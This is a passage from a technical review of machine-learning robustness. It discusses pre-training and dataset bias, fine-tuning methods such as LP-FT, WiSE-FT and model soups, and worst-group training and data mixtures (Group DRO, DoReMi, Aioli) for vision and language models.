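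To test the idea on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create four distribution shifts. In two of them, the test data contain nothing new. In the first, half the training images have a tint specific to their class and the rest have random tints, while all test images have random tints. In the second, half the classes are four times as common as the rest in training, and the test data reverse this. The other two introduce new tints or upside-down images at test time. Pre-trained ViT-B/32 networks had almost no effective robustness on the first two shifts and a substantial amount on the others.

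The one exception was that pre-training helped when 90% of the training images had their class's tint, probably because so few had other tints that the test images were almost new to the model. Some groups in common benchmarks are even rarer, such as waterbirds on land. This may be why better pre-training considerably raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, even though that shift comes from bias in the training data.

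Results on natural shifts were similar. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate which shifted images could have come from ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on images that looked unlike ImageNet than on those that resembled it. The difference remained after they adjusted for the difficulty of the images. But only 162 of nearly 51,000 sketches looked like ImageNet images, so the comparison for sketches rests on a small sample. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was low for both kinds of image, perhaps because the images in that test set are mainly harder than ImageNet's rather than unfamiliar.

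However, pre-training does not help with every unfamiliar input. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) trained a new last layer for CLIP on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on noisy ones. CLIP with a ResNet-50 was as accurate on clean digits as a network trained from scratch, but more than 40 points less accurate at the mildest noise level. Li and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training images contain very little of this kind of noise. The pre-trained networks were slightly worse on mildly rotated digits and much better on strongly rotated ones. The comparison favors the network trained from scratch, which could adapt all its layers to digits.

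Pre-training can even introduce a weakness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to recognize tennis balls in ImageNet and was then transferred to CIFAR-10, which has no tennis ball class. Tennis balls in an image still affected its predictions, whereas a model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

### Combining pre-training with methods against bias

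If pre-training does little to correct dataset bias, methods that target bias should still help a pre-trained model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the WILDS satellite images, where the test images come from later years than the training images and some regions of the world are rare. They fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 and then used DFR to retrain its last layer on balanced groups. Pre-training and DFR each produced some effective robustness, and combining them produced the most. Pre-training and DFR mostly corrected errors on different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either corrected alone.

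Another way to deal with bias is to change the fine-tuning data. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender to predict hair color. A CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on all of CelebA had hardly any effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 64 images. Half were original photographs, and half were copies in which an image-editing model had changed the hair from blond to non-blond or vice versa. The resulting model had high accuracy and high effective robustness.

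All 64 images showed women, so the model had to extrapolate to men. The pre-trained model did this better than models trained from scratch. Models trained from scratch on such edited images also became robust, but needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. The figure of 64 somewhat understates the data required, because the hyperparameter search averaged results over 32 different sets of 64 images.

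Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and more pre-training data cannot overcome dataset bias, but their experiments show only that pre-training did not remove the bias in ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 networks. The collection with a 1-billion-parameter model covers natural shifts of ImageNet and does not isolate bias, so the experiments do not show what happens as the network grows.

### Model size and worst-group accuracy

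Two other studies did vary network size on data with rare groups. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) changed the width or depth of ResNet, VGG and BERT networks, starting from random or pre-trained weights. It trained them with ERM, assuming that group labels were unknown. Increasing the size did not hurt worst-group accuracy in any setup, and among pre-trained models it consistently helped on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

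This does not contradict Sagawa and colleagues. Their large networks did worse on rare groups because reweighting had lost its effect, and ERM does not use reweighting. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pre-trained models for developers who lack group labels.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy when the developer also chose suitable pre-training and balanced the classes, but in certain cases they had worse. The method used to balance the classes also made a large difference. This is plausible because, in theory, discarding examples can change the solution that training reaches, while reweighting them may not.

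Balancing classes is easier than balancing groups, since it requires only the labels that training already uses. In a sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men with CelebA's proportions of blond hair, 240 women and 20 men are blond, and the other 1,740 people are not. Giving the two classes equal weight makes each blond man count 6.7 times as much as someone who isn't blond. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because men still make up only 8% of the blond class and 56% of the other, so gender remains a useful shortcut.

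A group-robustness method should be compared with a class-balanced version of ERM, because part of its apparent gain may come from balancing the classes. Neither study shows how such a gain changes with model size.

### How fine-tuning loses robustness

Fine-tuning can also destroy robustness that the model already had. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves this for a linear model with good pre-trained features and a large shift. A small invented example shows the mechanism. The model's output is

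$$v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ compute a feature and $v$ is the last layer. The correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. Pre-training has already found the right feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, but the last layer is new and starts at $v = 0$.

In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always 0, so $b_2$ receives no gradient and the model fits the data once $v b_1 = 1$. Gradient descent on the squared error changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. With very small steps, it keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant at −1, so training ends at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. For a new input with $x_1 = -0.9$ and $x_2 = 1$, the correct output is 0.1, but the model outputs $-0.9 + 0.79 = -0.11$. The sign is wrong because the last layer has adjusted to the change in $b_1$ and no longer suits $b_2$.

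Linear probing avoids this by training only the last layer. In the example, it reaches $v = 1$, which is right for every input. In the paper's theory, linear probing has a lower OOD error than full fine-tuning but a higher ID error, because frozen features cannot adapt to the new task. LP-FT starts with linear probing and then fine-tunes the whole network. When fine-tuning begins, the last layer is already nearly right, so the errors are small and the features change little.

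LP-FT protects what the model learned in pre-training about inputs that the fine-tuning data do not cover, but it has no obvious way to correct a bias in the fine-tuning data. In the experiments with tinted images and unequal classes, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that its effective robustness was no higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Averaging weights

Another remedy comes after fine-tuning and needs no further training. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which mixes the parameters of the original zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, with those of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

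$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

The original model usually does better under shift and the fine-tuned one does better on ID data.

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, mixing the weights is the same as mixing the two models' outputs. Suppose a positive score means a correct answer, and that on a sketch the original model scores 0.8 and the fine-tuned model scores −0.2. On a typical photograph from the new task, suppose they score −0.1 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture scores 0.3 on the sketch and 0.4 on the photograph, so it gets both right. Mixing works when each model is more confident where it is right than where it is wrong.

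When fine-tuning changes all layers, the two procedures are no longer the same, and mixing weights is not guaranteed to work. The paper nevertheless found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A likely reason is that the fine-tuned model started from the original one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that mixing in the zero-shot model can also help against dataset bias, since that model was never trained on the biased dataset.

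WiSE-FT needs an original model that can already do the task. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) extended it to models without a zero-shot classifier by mixing a linear-probed model with one fine-tuned by LP-FT.

*Model soups* (2022) averages several fine-tuned models instead of keeping only the one with the best validation score. A hyperparameter search produces these models anyway, so averaging them takes little extra compute. The experiments included a ViT-G/14, which has nearly 2 billion parameters. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* that model soups improved both ID and OOD accuracy.

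### A reversal after fine-tuning on small datasets

Hwang and colleagues tested these remedies on backbones with very different amounts of pre-training, and found that the models with the most pre-training data could end up the least robust. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet. These include sketches, cartoons, corrupted images and photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. They fine-tuned each model on one of the eight datasets, tested it on the other seven and repeated this for every choice of fine-tuning dataset. For fine-tuning dataset $i$, the score is

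$$RI_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{pre}^{(j)}\right),$$

where $n = 8$, $A_i^{(j)}$ is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on dataset $j$, and $A_{pre}^{(j)}$ is the accuracy before fine-tuning. The average over all eight choices is negative if fine-tuning made the model less accurate on the other datasets.

The table shows average OOD accuracy for ViT-B/16 models. Each figure after fine-tuning is the average accuracy before fine-tuning plus the published average change. All the models had already been trained on ordinary ImageNet, so they had the same set of classes. The soup averages the weights of the original model, the ordinary fine-tuned model and two models fine-tuned with penalties against forgetting.

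| Pre-training data | Images | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | LP-FT | WiSE-FT | Soup | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 42.7% | 44.0% | 45.0% | 46.3% | 46.6% | 43.4% |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 57.8% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 60.6% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 42.5% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 61.5% | 23.4% | 24.4% | 39.9% | 43.6% | 59.5% |

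(The paper gives two different sets of scores for one of the eight datasets. Using the other set would lower most of these averages by about a point.)

Before fine-tuning, the models with more pre-training data were more robust, but ordinary fine-tuning reversed the order. The LAION-2B model lost 38 points and ended more than 20 points below the model trained only on ImageNet. LP-FT barely helped it. WiSE-FT and the soup recovered about half the loss, but it still ended below the ImageNet model given the same treatment.

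With linear probing, which trains only the last layer, the reversal disappeared. The LAION-2B model kept 59.5% accuracy, almost as much as the best result in the table. The finding therefore applies to full fine-tuning, and a developer who used linear probing would still benefit from the larger pre-training set. However, linear probing fits the new data less well. On ImageNet-R, for instance, it classified 88.4% of the fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 99.8% for full fine-tuning.

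In the same table, weight averaging helped more on the models with the most pre-training. WiSE-FT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was 2.3 points for the ImageNet model, 7.2 for the ImageNet-21K model, 19.9 for OpenAI's model and 16.5 for the LAION-2B model. The models with more pre-training lost more in fine-tuning, so the method had more to recover.

Those results use equal shares of the original and fine-tuned weights. Hwang and colleagues also tried other ratios, and a mixture with only a 10% share of fine-tuned weights reduced the LAION-2B model's loss to 2.4 points. They chose this ratio using the test scores, so the result is a best case that a developer without those scores might not have achieved. A model so close to the original may also have learned little of the new task.

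### Possible causes of the reversal

The two models that collapsed had been pre-trained with CLIP's method on pairs of images and captions, while the other two had been trained on labeled images, so the cause could have been the pre-training method rather than the amount of data. To check this, Hwang and colleagues compared CLIP models with each other, without the intermediate training on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average accuracy of a ViT-B/32 by 7.3 points to about 31% after pre-training on 100 million LAION images, by 23.8 points to about 19% after 400 million, and by 33.0 points to about 16% after 2 billion. Fine-tuning therefore reversed the order here too, and the model pre-trained on the most data ended up the least accurate.

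This is good evidence that CLIP's training method alone does not explain the collapse. But the 100 million images come from a separate project on CLIP's tendency to read text in pictures, so they may also differ in content. Architecture also mattered. Among models pre-trained with CLIP on LAION-2B, a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) lost 16.9 points and a ViT-B/16 lost 37.4.

The benchmark's unusual styles don't explain the collapse either. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the ImageNet validation set, which contains ordinary photographs much like those the models had already trained on. The LAION-2B model's accuracy still dropped from 68.8% to 36.3% on ImageNet-R and from 55.4% to 23.4% on sketches. The ImageNet-21K model lost only 2.7 and 3.8 points on the same two tests.

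In the same experiment, however, the LAION-2B model lost 16.2 points on ImageNet-V2, whose images closely resemble the fine-tuning data. In another test, which used small subsets of the ImageNet training set, accuracy fell on both the standard validation set and shifted data. The fine-tuning was damaging the model in general, including its robustness. A developer would notice the drop on ordinary validation data and would probably change the procedure.

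The fine-tuning procedure is thus a plausible cause. Hwang and colleagues used the same optimizer and learning rate, 0.001, for all models in the main comparison. They also tried the LAION-2B model with learning rates as low as 0.00005. The lower rates reduced the loss, but the model still lost much more than the ImageNet-21K model did at 0.001. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the loss worse. Repeated runs with different random seeds gave nearly identical results, so the results are not due to chance.

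These checks do not rule out that a gentler fine-tuning procedure might change the results. For fine-tuning on few ImageNet examples, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* used a learning rate of 0.00001 because it gave better ID accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a different optimizer, AdamW, and chose the learning rate separately for each model. Learning rates for different optimizers aren't directly comparable, but tuning the learning rate separately for each backbone would have made the comparison fairer.

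With more fine-tuning images per class, the CLIP models' accuracy recovered on both ImageNet and the shifted datasets. The reversal therefore occurs mainly when developers fully fine-tune a model on a small dataset, which is a common way to use a foundation model. Fine-tuning on photographs of 196 types of car, a task with entirely different labels, produced an even more extreme reversal. This fine-tuning reduced a LAION-2B CLIP model's average accuracy on the shifted ImageNet datasets from 48.7% to 4.8%, while the model pre-trained on 100 million images fell from 38.6% to 28.6%.

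One weakness of the benchmark is that its datasets overlap. The cartoons, drawings and corrupted images are all altered versions of the same ImageNet validation photographs, and ImageNet-R shares images with ImageNet-Sketch. Fine-tuning on one of these datasets can therefore teach a model the labels of images in another. This probably inflates some scores, but it can't explain why the CLIP models did so badly.

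### Gains at different model sizes

The experiments so far varied the pre-training data much more than the network. ImageNet-RIB also includes three vision transformers of different sizes, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21K with the same augmentation and patch size. The table shows the average change in OOD accuracy, in points, after fine-tuning.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | LP-FT | WiSE-FT | Soup |
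|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | about 22 million | −2.3 | −0.8 | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | about 86 million | −5.5 | −2.6 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | about 304 million | −2.1 | −3.5 | +2.3 | +2.5 |

WiSE-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.1 points on the smallest network, 7.2 on the middle one and 4.4 on the largest, removing about 9%, 15% and 12% of the errors. The gain did not clearly shrink or grow across this fourteenfold range of sizes. LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning on the two smaller networks but did 1.4 points worse on the largest. All three networks used the same learning rate, so this reversal could disappear if the rate were tuned separately for each.

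Li and colleagues found a much larger reversal in networks trained from scratch. They used ERM and more than 20 domain generalization methods to train a network with 0.37 million parameters and a ResNet-50 with about 25 million on clean and slightly noisy digits. The table shows the accuracy of ERM and three of the other methods at two stronger noise levels. VREx penalizes differences in loss between training domains, Mixup blends pairs of images, and spectral decoupling penalizes large output scores.

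| Method | Small network, moderate noise | ResNet-50, moderate noise | Small network, stronger noise | ResNet-50, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 97.4% | 26.5% | 54.8% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 64.6% | 53.4% | 17.4% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 85.4% | 69.2% | 26.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 76.5% |

VREx and Mixup were far better than ERM on the small network and far worse on the ResNet-50. Spectral decoupling beat ERM on both, and under stronger noise its lead grew from about 9 points to 22. A developer who relied on the small network's ranking would have chosen the wrong method for the large one.

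Each figure is the average of the best three out of 20 runs, chosen by accuracy at the moderate noise level. Twenty random settings may not have included a good one for VREx or Mixup on the larger network, and ERM's score on the ResNet-50 under stronger noise varied by almost 15 points between runs. Handwritten digits with added noise are also very different from the tasks of a foundation model. Still, at moderate noise, ERM on the ResNet-50 beat every method on the small network, so switching to the larger network improved accuracy more than any of the methods did on the small one.

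Weight averaging is easy to apply to language models because it does not depend on the type of data. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on reasoning problems. As fine-tuning continues, the model's first answer tends to improve, but its repeated attempts become less varied. Averaging early and late weights was meant to keep both the better first answers and the variety. After fine-tuning on a general reasoning dataset, the averaged model was more likely to solve competition mathematics problems within a given number of attempts. Reinforcement learning also reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than from an early or late version of the fine-tuned model. These gains are in reasoning, not in accuracy under a measured distribution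 shift, so they are only indirect evidence that WiSE-FT makes language models more robust.

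## Worst-group training of language models at several sizes

A model cannot fit all its data in single-pass pre-training, so example weights should keep their effect. *DoReMi* is the most direct test so far of whether worst-group training then helps. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford trained language models from scratch with Group DRO at four sizes, from 280 million to 1 billion parameters, and compared each with an ordinary model of the same size. The groups were the 22 domains of The Pile, an 800 GB text collection that includes web pages, computer code, legal documents and e-mails.

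### How DoReMi chooses a data mixture

DoReMi compares the model's loss with that of a reference model to avoid giving extra weight to text that is just hard to predict. In an invented example, the model has a loss of 3.0 per token on chat logs and 1.5 on code, while the reference model has losses of 2.9 and 1.0. Ordinary Group DRO would give more weight to the chat logs because the model's loss is higher there. DoReMi would instead give more weight to code, because the model's excess loss over the reference model is 0.5 on code and only 0.1 on chat logs.

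The method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on the default mixture of domains.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with Group DRO, raising the weights of the domains where its excess loss is highest.
3. Average the domain weights over all the steps of the proxy's training.
4. Draw a new training set in which each domain's share equals its average weight, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

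With $k$ domains, the proxy's objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \left[ L_i(\theta) - L_i^{ref} \right],$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss per token in domain $i$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. After each batch, an exponentiated gradient step updates the weights:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i \, e^{\eta \lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j \, e^{\eta \lambda_j}}.$$

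Here $\lambda_i$ is the excess loss in domain $i$ on that batch, and the researchers set $\eta$ to 1. Tokens that the proxy predicts better than the reference count as zero. A small correction keeps every weight above zero. If three domains start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, one update moves the weights to 44%, 29% and 27%. Ten such updates would give the first domain 98% of the weight, unless the proxy improves on that domain in the meantime.

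Subtracting the reference loss was essential. When the researchers chose the mixture by the proxy's raw loss instead, a 280M model trained on it did worse than the baseline in every domain, including its worst domain, which the method was meant to improve.

DoReMi trains its final, large model with an ordinary average loss on a different mixture of text, not with Group DRO. DoReMi's success with that model is therefore evidence that Group DRO can find a good mixture. The quality of the proxy models shows whether Group DRO itself trains a good language model.

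### Models trained directly with Group DRO

The table gives log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each token of held-out text. Lower is better. The log-perplexities are unweighted averages over the 22 domains, and the counts are the number of domains in which the model beat the baseline of its size.

| Size | Baseline: ordinary training, default mixture | Proxy: Group DRO | Domains better | Ordinary training, DoReMi mixture | Domains better |
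|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280M | 2.32 | 2.27 | 19 | 2.13 | 22 |
| 510M | 2.08 | 2.18 | 0 | 2.06 | 15 |
| 760M | 1.97 | 2.10 | 0 | 1.94 | 17 |
| 1B | 1.87 | 2.02 | 0 | 1.83 | 19 |

Group DRO improved the 280M model but harmed the three larger ones, by 0.10, 0.13 and 0.15. Log-perplexity on the worst domain likewise fell from 2.39 to 2.33 at 280M but rose from 1.94 to 2.11 at 1B.

The larger proxies also failed on their own objective. The reference model, which trains on the default mixture as the baseline does, has zero excess loss in every domain by definition. The 1B proxy did worse than the baseline in all 22 domains, so its excess loss on held-out text was positive in every one.

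*DoReMi* attributes the proxies' poor results to the difference between reweighting and resampling. A proxy samples every domain equally and multiplies each domain's loss by its weight, while the final model samples more text from domains with high weights. For a given set of weights, both methods produce the same gradient on average, but reweighting makes it noisier. A proxy's batch of 512 examples contains about 23 from each domain. The 280M run ended with an average weight of 61% on Pile-CC, a large collection of web pages, so about 23 examples would supply 61% of the gradient. If gradients vary about equally in all domains, such a batch is roughly as noisy as 60 equally weighted examples.

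This could explain why every proxy did worse than the ordinary model trained on the mixture that proxy had found, by 0.14 at 280M, 0.12 at 510M, 0.16 at 760M and 0.19 at 1B. It explains the growth of the gap less well, because the 1B run's batches should have been less noisy. Its average weights were more even, and the same estimate gives about 140 examples for them, although averages can hide short periods with extreme weights.

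The gap also barely changed between 280M and 510M, where Group DRO went from helping to hurting. The benefit of the better mixture, however, fell from 0.19 to 0.02, so it more than offset the harm from reweighting at 280M but not at the larger sizes. A version of Group DRO that resamples the data might therefore avoid much of this harm, as the researchers suggest, but they did not test one.

Memorization may have contributed too. Sampling all domains equally gives the small Enron e-mail collection 15 times its default share, so a proxy model probably trains on many of the e-mails repeatedly. Larger models fit repeated text more easily, and reweighting loses its effect on text that a model has almost memorized. The experiments do not separate this effect from the noise.

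### Mixtures from small models in an 8B model

The researchers then trained 8B models on data mixtures chosen using proxy models of four sizes. Accuracy in the table is the average over five tasks, such as answering trivia questions, with one worked example in the prompt.

| Source of the mixture | Average log-perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 1.64 | 20.03% |
| 70M proxy | 1.53 | 21.11% |
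| 150M proxy | 1.52 | 22.51% |
| 280M proxy | 1.40 | 26.56% |
| 1B proxy | 1.54 | 22.35% |

All four mixtures beat the default in every domain. The 280M proxy's mixture was the best by a wide margin. The 8B model trained on it reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The 1B proxy took more compute to train and gave a smaller gain. The researchers suspect that Group DRO works less well at that size, which fits the proxies' own results. The tables give single figures without error margins, so the 280M proxy's advantage could partly be luck.

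The two mixtures also differ a lot. The 280M proxy raised Pile-CC from 11% of the data to 61%, whereas the 1B proxy gave it 12% and put 33% on another collection of web pages, OpenWebText2. According to *DoReMi*, the rest of the pattern is similar, but there are large exceptions, such as abstracts of medical papers, which made up 1% of one mixture and 15% of the other. The researchers think the optimization may have several local solutions.

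It may seem odd that a model can improve in a domain after seeing less of it. The paper's appendix explains this with a simple model that estimates how often each token occurs in a domain. After $n$ tokens, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{nH + s^2 \Delta}{(n+s)^2},$$

where $H$ measures how unpredictable the tokens are, $\Delta$ how far the model's initial guess is from the truth, and $s$ how many observations that guess is worth.

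An invented example has three domains, each with three possible tokens, and a model that initially considers all tokens equally likely, with $s = 1$. One domain is random, one always repeats the same token, and in the third the tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training on 10 tokens from each domain gives errors of 0.055, 0.006 and 0.040, respectively. Using no tokens from the random domain, 12 from the repetitive one and 18 from the third lowers the errors to 0, 0.004 and 0.024. The model's initial guess was already right for the random domain, so more data only added noise, and the repetitive domain needs very few examples. The researchers suggest that real domains at either extreme similarly need less text, and that what the model learns from the domains in between carries over to the rest.

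### Whether the gain shrinks with size

Training a proxy as large as the final model saves no compute, but it shows how the procedure behaves as both models grow. *DoReMi* reports that the gain in downstream accuracy did not shrink between 280M and 1B parameters. The gain was about 3 points at most sizes, but not at 510M, and averaged about 2 points.

The perplexity results are less favorable. The gain was 0.19 at 280M, then 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 at the larger sizes, which means the mixture raised the probability of a typical token by about 21% in the smallest model and by 2% to 4% in the others. Because the gain dropped sharply once and then rose slightly, the pattern may be due more to the 280M mixture than to size. Accuracy on five tasks and perplexity over 22 domains measure different things, so the two results can both be right, but the claim that the benefit does not shrink holds only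 for accuracy.

The perplexity gains when the proxy and the main model were the same size probably fell because the larger proxies found worse mixtures, rather than because larger models benefit less from a good one. Both mixtures helped an 8B model more than a model the size of the proxy. The 280M proxy's mixture lowered log-perplexity by 0.19 in a 280M model and by 0.24 in an 8B model. The 1B proxy's mixture lowered it by 0.04 in a 1B model and by 0.10 in an 8B model.

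Two features of the setup limit this conclusion. First, all models trained for the same number of steps, on at most 105 billion tokens, so the 8B model had only about 13 tokens per parameter while the 280M model had about 375. Developers usually train larger models on more data. Second, the held-out text came from the same 22 domains as the training text, so those results are evidence about changes in the proportions of known domains. Only the downstream tasks provide any evidence about new kinds of text.

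### Equal sampling as a baseline

The Pile's default weights were chosen heuristically and may have been easy to beat. On the GLaM dataset, which has eight domains, the baseline gave every domain equal weight. One round of DoReMi then produced an 8B model about as accurate as the baseline. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, did as well as weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. The DoReMi researchers think the effect may be smaller than on the Pile because GLaM has fewer domains, but the stronger baseline could also explain it.

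Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, tested this baseline more systematically. They trained 160M-parameter models on six combinations of text sources and compared equal sampling with several methods for choosing the mixture, including DoReMi. Each of the earlier methods had worse perplexity than equal sampling on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points, even though equal sampling needs no extra training runs.

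They traced the problem to assumptions about how sources affect each other. For DoReMi and two related methods, they showed that the update rule amounts to assuming

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - b^t \sum_{j} A_{ij}^t \, p_j^t,$$

where $p_j^t$ is the share of source $j$ in round $t$ and $A_{ij}^t$ says how much training on source $j$ lowers the loss on source $i$. Equations of this kind fitted real training runs well, explaining about 97% of the variation on average. But the methods filled in poor values for $A$, and those whose values were further off tended to do worse against equal sampling.

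DoReMi in effect sets $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, as if training on code could never help with mathematics. But the DoReMi paper explains its results by transfer between domains. The mixture may have worked on The Pile partly because of this transfer, which the algorithm is not designed to optimize.

The new method, also called Aioli, estimates $A$ during training from the losses so far. It beat equal sampling on all six combinations, by 0.27 points of perplexity on average. Chen and colleagues then used Aioli to adjust, during a full-length run, mixtures that other methods had learned in shortened runs. This improved the result in 28 of 30 cases, which suggests that a mixture learned in a short run often does not suit a long one.

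These results suggest that DoReMi does not reliably improve average performance, but they do not test worst-group performance, because the comparison used average perplexity. Five of the six combinations had only two or three sources, whereas DoReMi's clearest success was with 22. All the models had 160M parameters, so it is unclear whether equal sampling remains as strong a baseline for larger ones.

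### Worst-group objectives after pre-training

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers, train it on human preferences between pairs of answers, or use reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for answers it generates. Researchers can compute each method's loss separately for each group of prompts. For example answers, the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer. For preferences, it is the negative log-probability that the model ranks the pair as people did. In reinforcement learning, it can be the negative average reward. A worst-group objective minimizes the highest group loss, as in ordinary Group DRO. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) used such an objective to reduce social bias in BERT-type models.

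In reinforcement learning, the worst group may provide nothing to learn from. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to each prompt and compares them with each other. (The "group" in its name is this set of answers, not a group of prompts.) Answer $j$, with reward $r_j$, gets the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and no weight on the prompt makes any difference. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all of four attempts in 92% of cases. With 16 attempts, this falls to 72%, so extra attempts can help where extra weight cannot.

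Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, tried both remedies separately on mathematics problems. They group problems by how often the model has recently found a right answer within eight attempts, and update the groups as the model improves. One method gives more weight to groups with a higher smoothed loss, using an exponential rule like DoReMi's. The other leaves the weights unchanged and varies the number of answers per problem, but keeps the average at four.

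In theory, the number of answers per problem should be proportional to the square root of a group's gradient variance. For two equally common groups with variances of 1 and 9, this means two answers per problem in the first group and six in the second. The average noise is then 20% lower than with four per problem in both groups, for the same total number of answers.

In what Panaganti and colleagues call a toy study on MATH, a set of competition problems, ordinary GRPO solved 33.9% of the problems in its worst group at the first attempt. Group DRO with fixed classes of problems solved 37.7%, and the new weighting method solved 39.6%. They report one figure per method. This is their only direct comparison of worst-group accuracy, because their main experiments report averages over whole benchmarks.

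Late in training in those main experiments, the weighting method put most of its weight on groups where the model had found a right answer within eight attempts in 60% to 90% of recent checks, rather than on the hardest problems. GRPO can learn most easily from problems like these. The method therefore works partly as a curriculum, and its gains are only indirect evidence for worst-group training.

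### Reweighting parts of an answer

Researchers can also apply the idea without defining groups of prompts. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, divide each answer into up to eight spans, with the cuts at tokens to which the model gave less than 5% probability. Such tokens often mark the start of a new step in the reasoning. Training then minimizes the worst weighted average of the span losses, but the weights may move only a limited distance from equal ones. This prevents a single difficult span from dominating the update. In one version of the method, the objective simplifies to

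$$\bar{L} + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(L)},$$

the mean of the span losses plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Jin and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.1, which adds about a third of a standard deviation.

The baseline was the same reinforcement learning algorithm without the robust objective. On an 8B-parameter Llama model, the robust method raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, from 18.0% to 22.4%, and training took 1.16 times as long. An 8B Qwen model gained 8.4 points on one programming benchmark and 0.6 and 2.1 points on two others. On the benchmark with the 8.4-point gain, plain fine-tuning on example answers scored slightly higher than the robust method, so the baseline there was weak.

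The results give little support to the claim of greater robustness, because most of the method's improvement in mathematics did not carry over from English to Spanish. On school mathematics problems in English, which were the closest to the training data, accuracy rose by 5.5 points, from 73.2% to 78.7%. On the same problems in Spanish, it rose by only 0.8 points, from 66.0% to 66.8%, so the gap between the languages grew from 7.2 points to 11.9. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two models learned different tasks, so the experiments cannot show the effect of model size.

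### Following the worst source during training

Which source of data is worst can change many times in a run. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, counted an average of 20 to 41 changes per 1,000 steps, depending on the type of training. They therefore judge an algorithm by its dynamic minimax regret,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_k \mu_k(\theta_t) \; - \; T \max_k \mu_k(\theta^*),$$

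where $\mu_k$ is the expected loss on source $k$, $\theta_t$ are the parameters at step $t$, and $\theta^*$ are the parameters with the lowest possible worst-source loss. The regret is small only if the algorithm keeps up with the worst source throughout training. Doing well on one source that was often the worst is not enough.

Tracking the loss on every source exactly would require testing the model on all of them at each step. The DUCB algorithm avoids this by training on one source per step and recording the loss already computed for training. It selects the source with the highest sum of a recent average loss and a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_k}$, where $N_k$ counts the recent steps on source $k$. When a source is not sampled for a while, $N_k$ shrinks and the bonus grows until the algorithm selects that source again. Each step took 21.94 seconds, compared with 21.90 seconds for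 uniform sampling.

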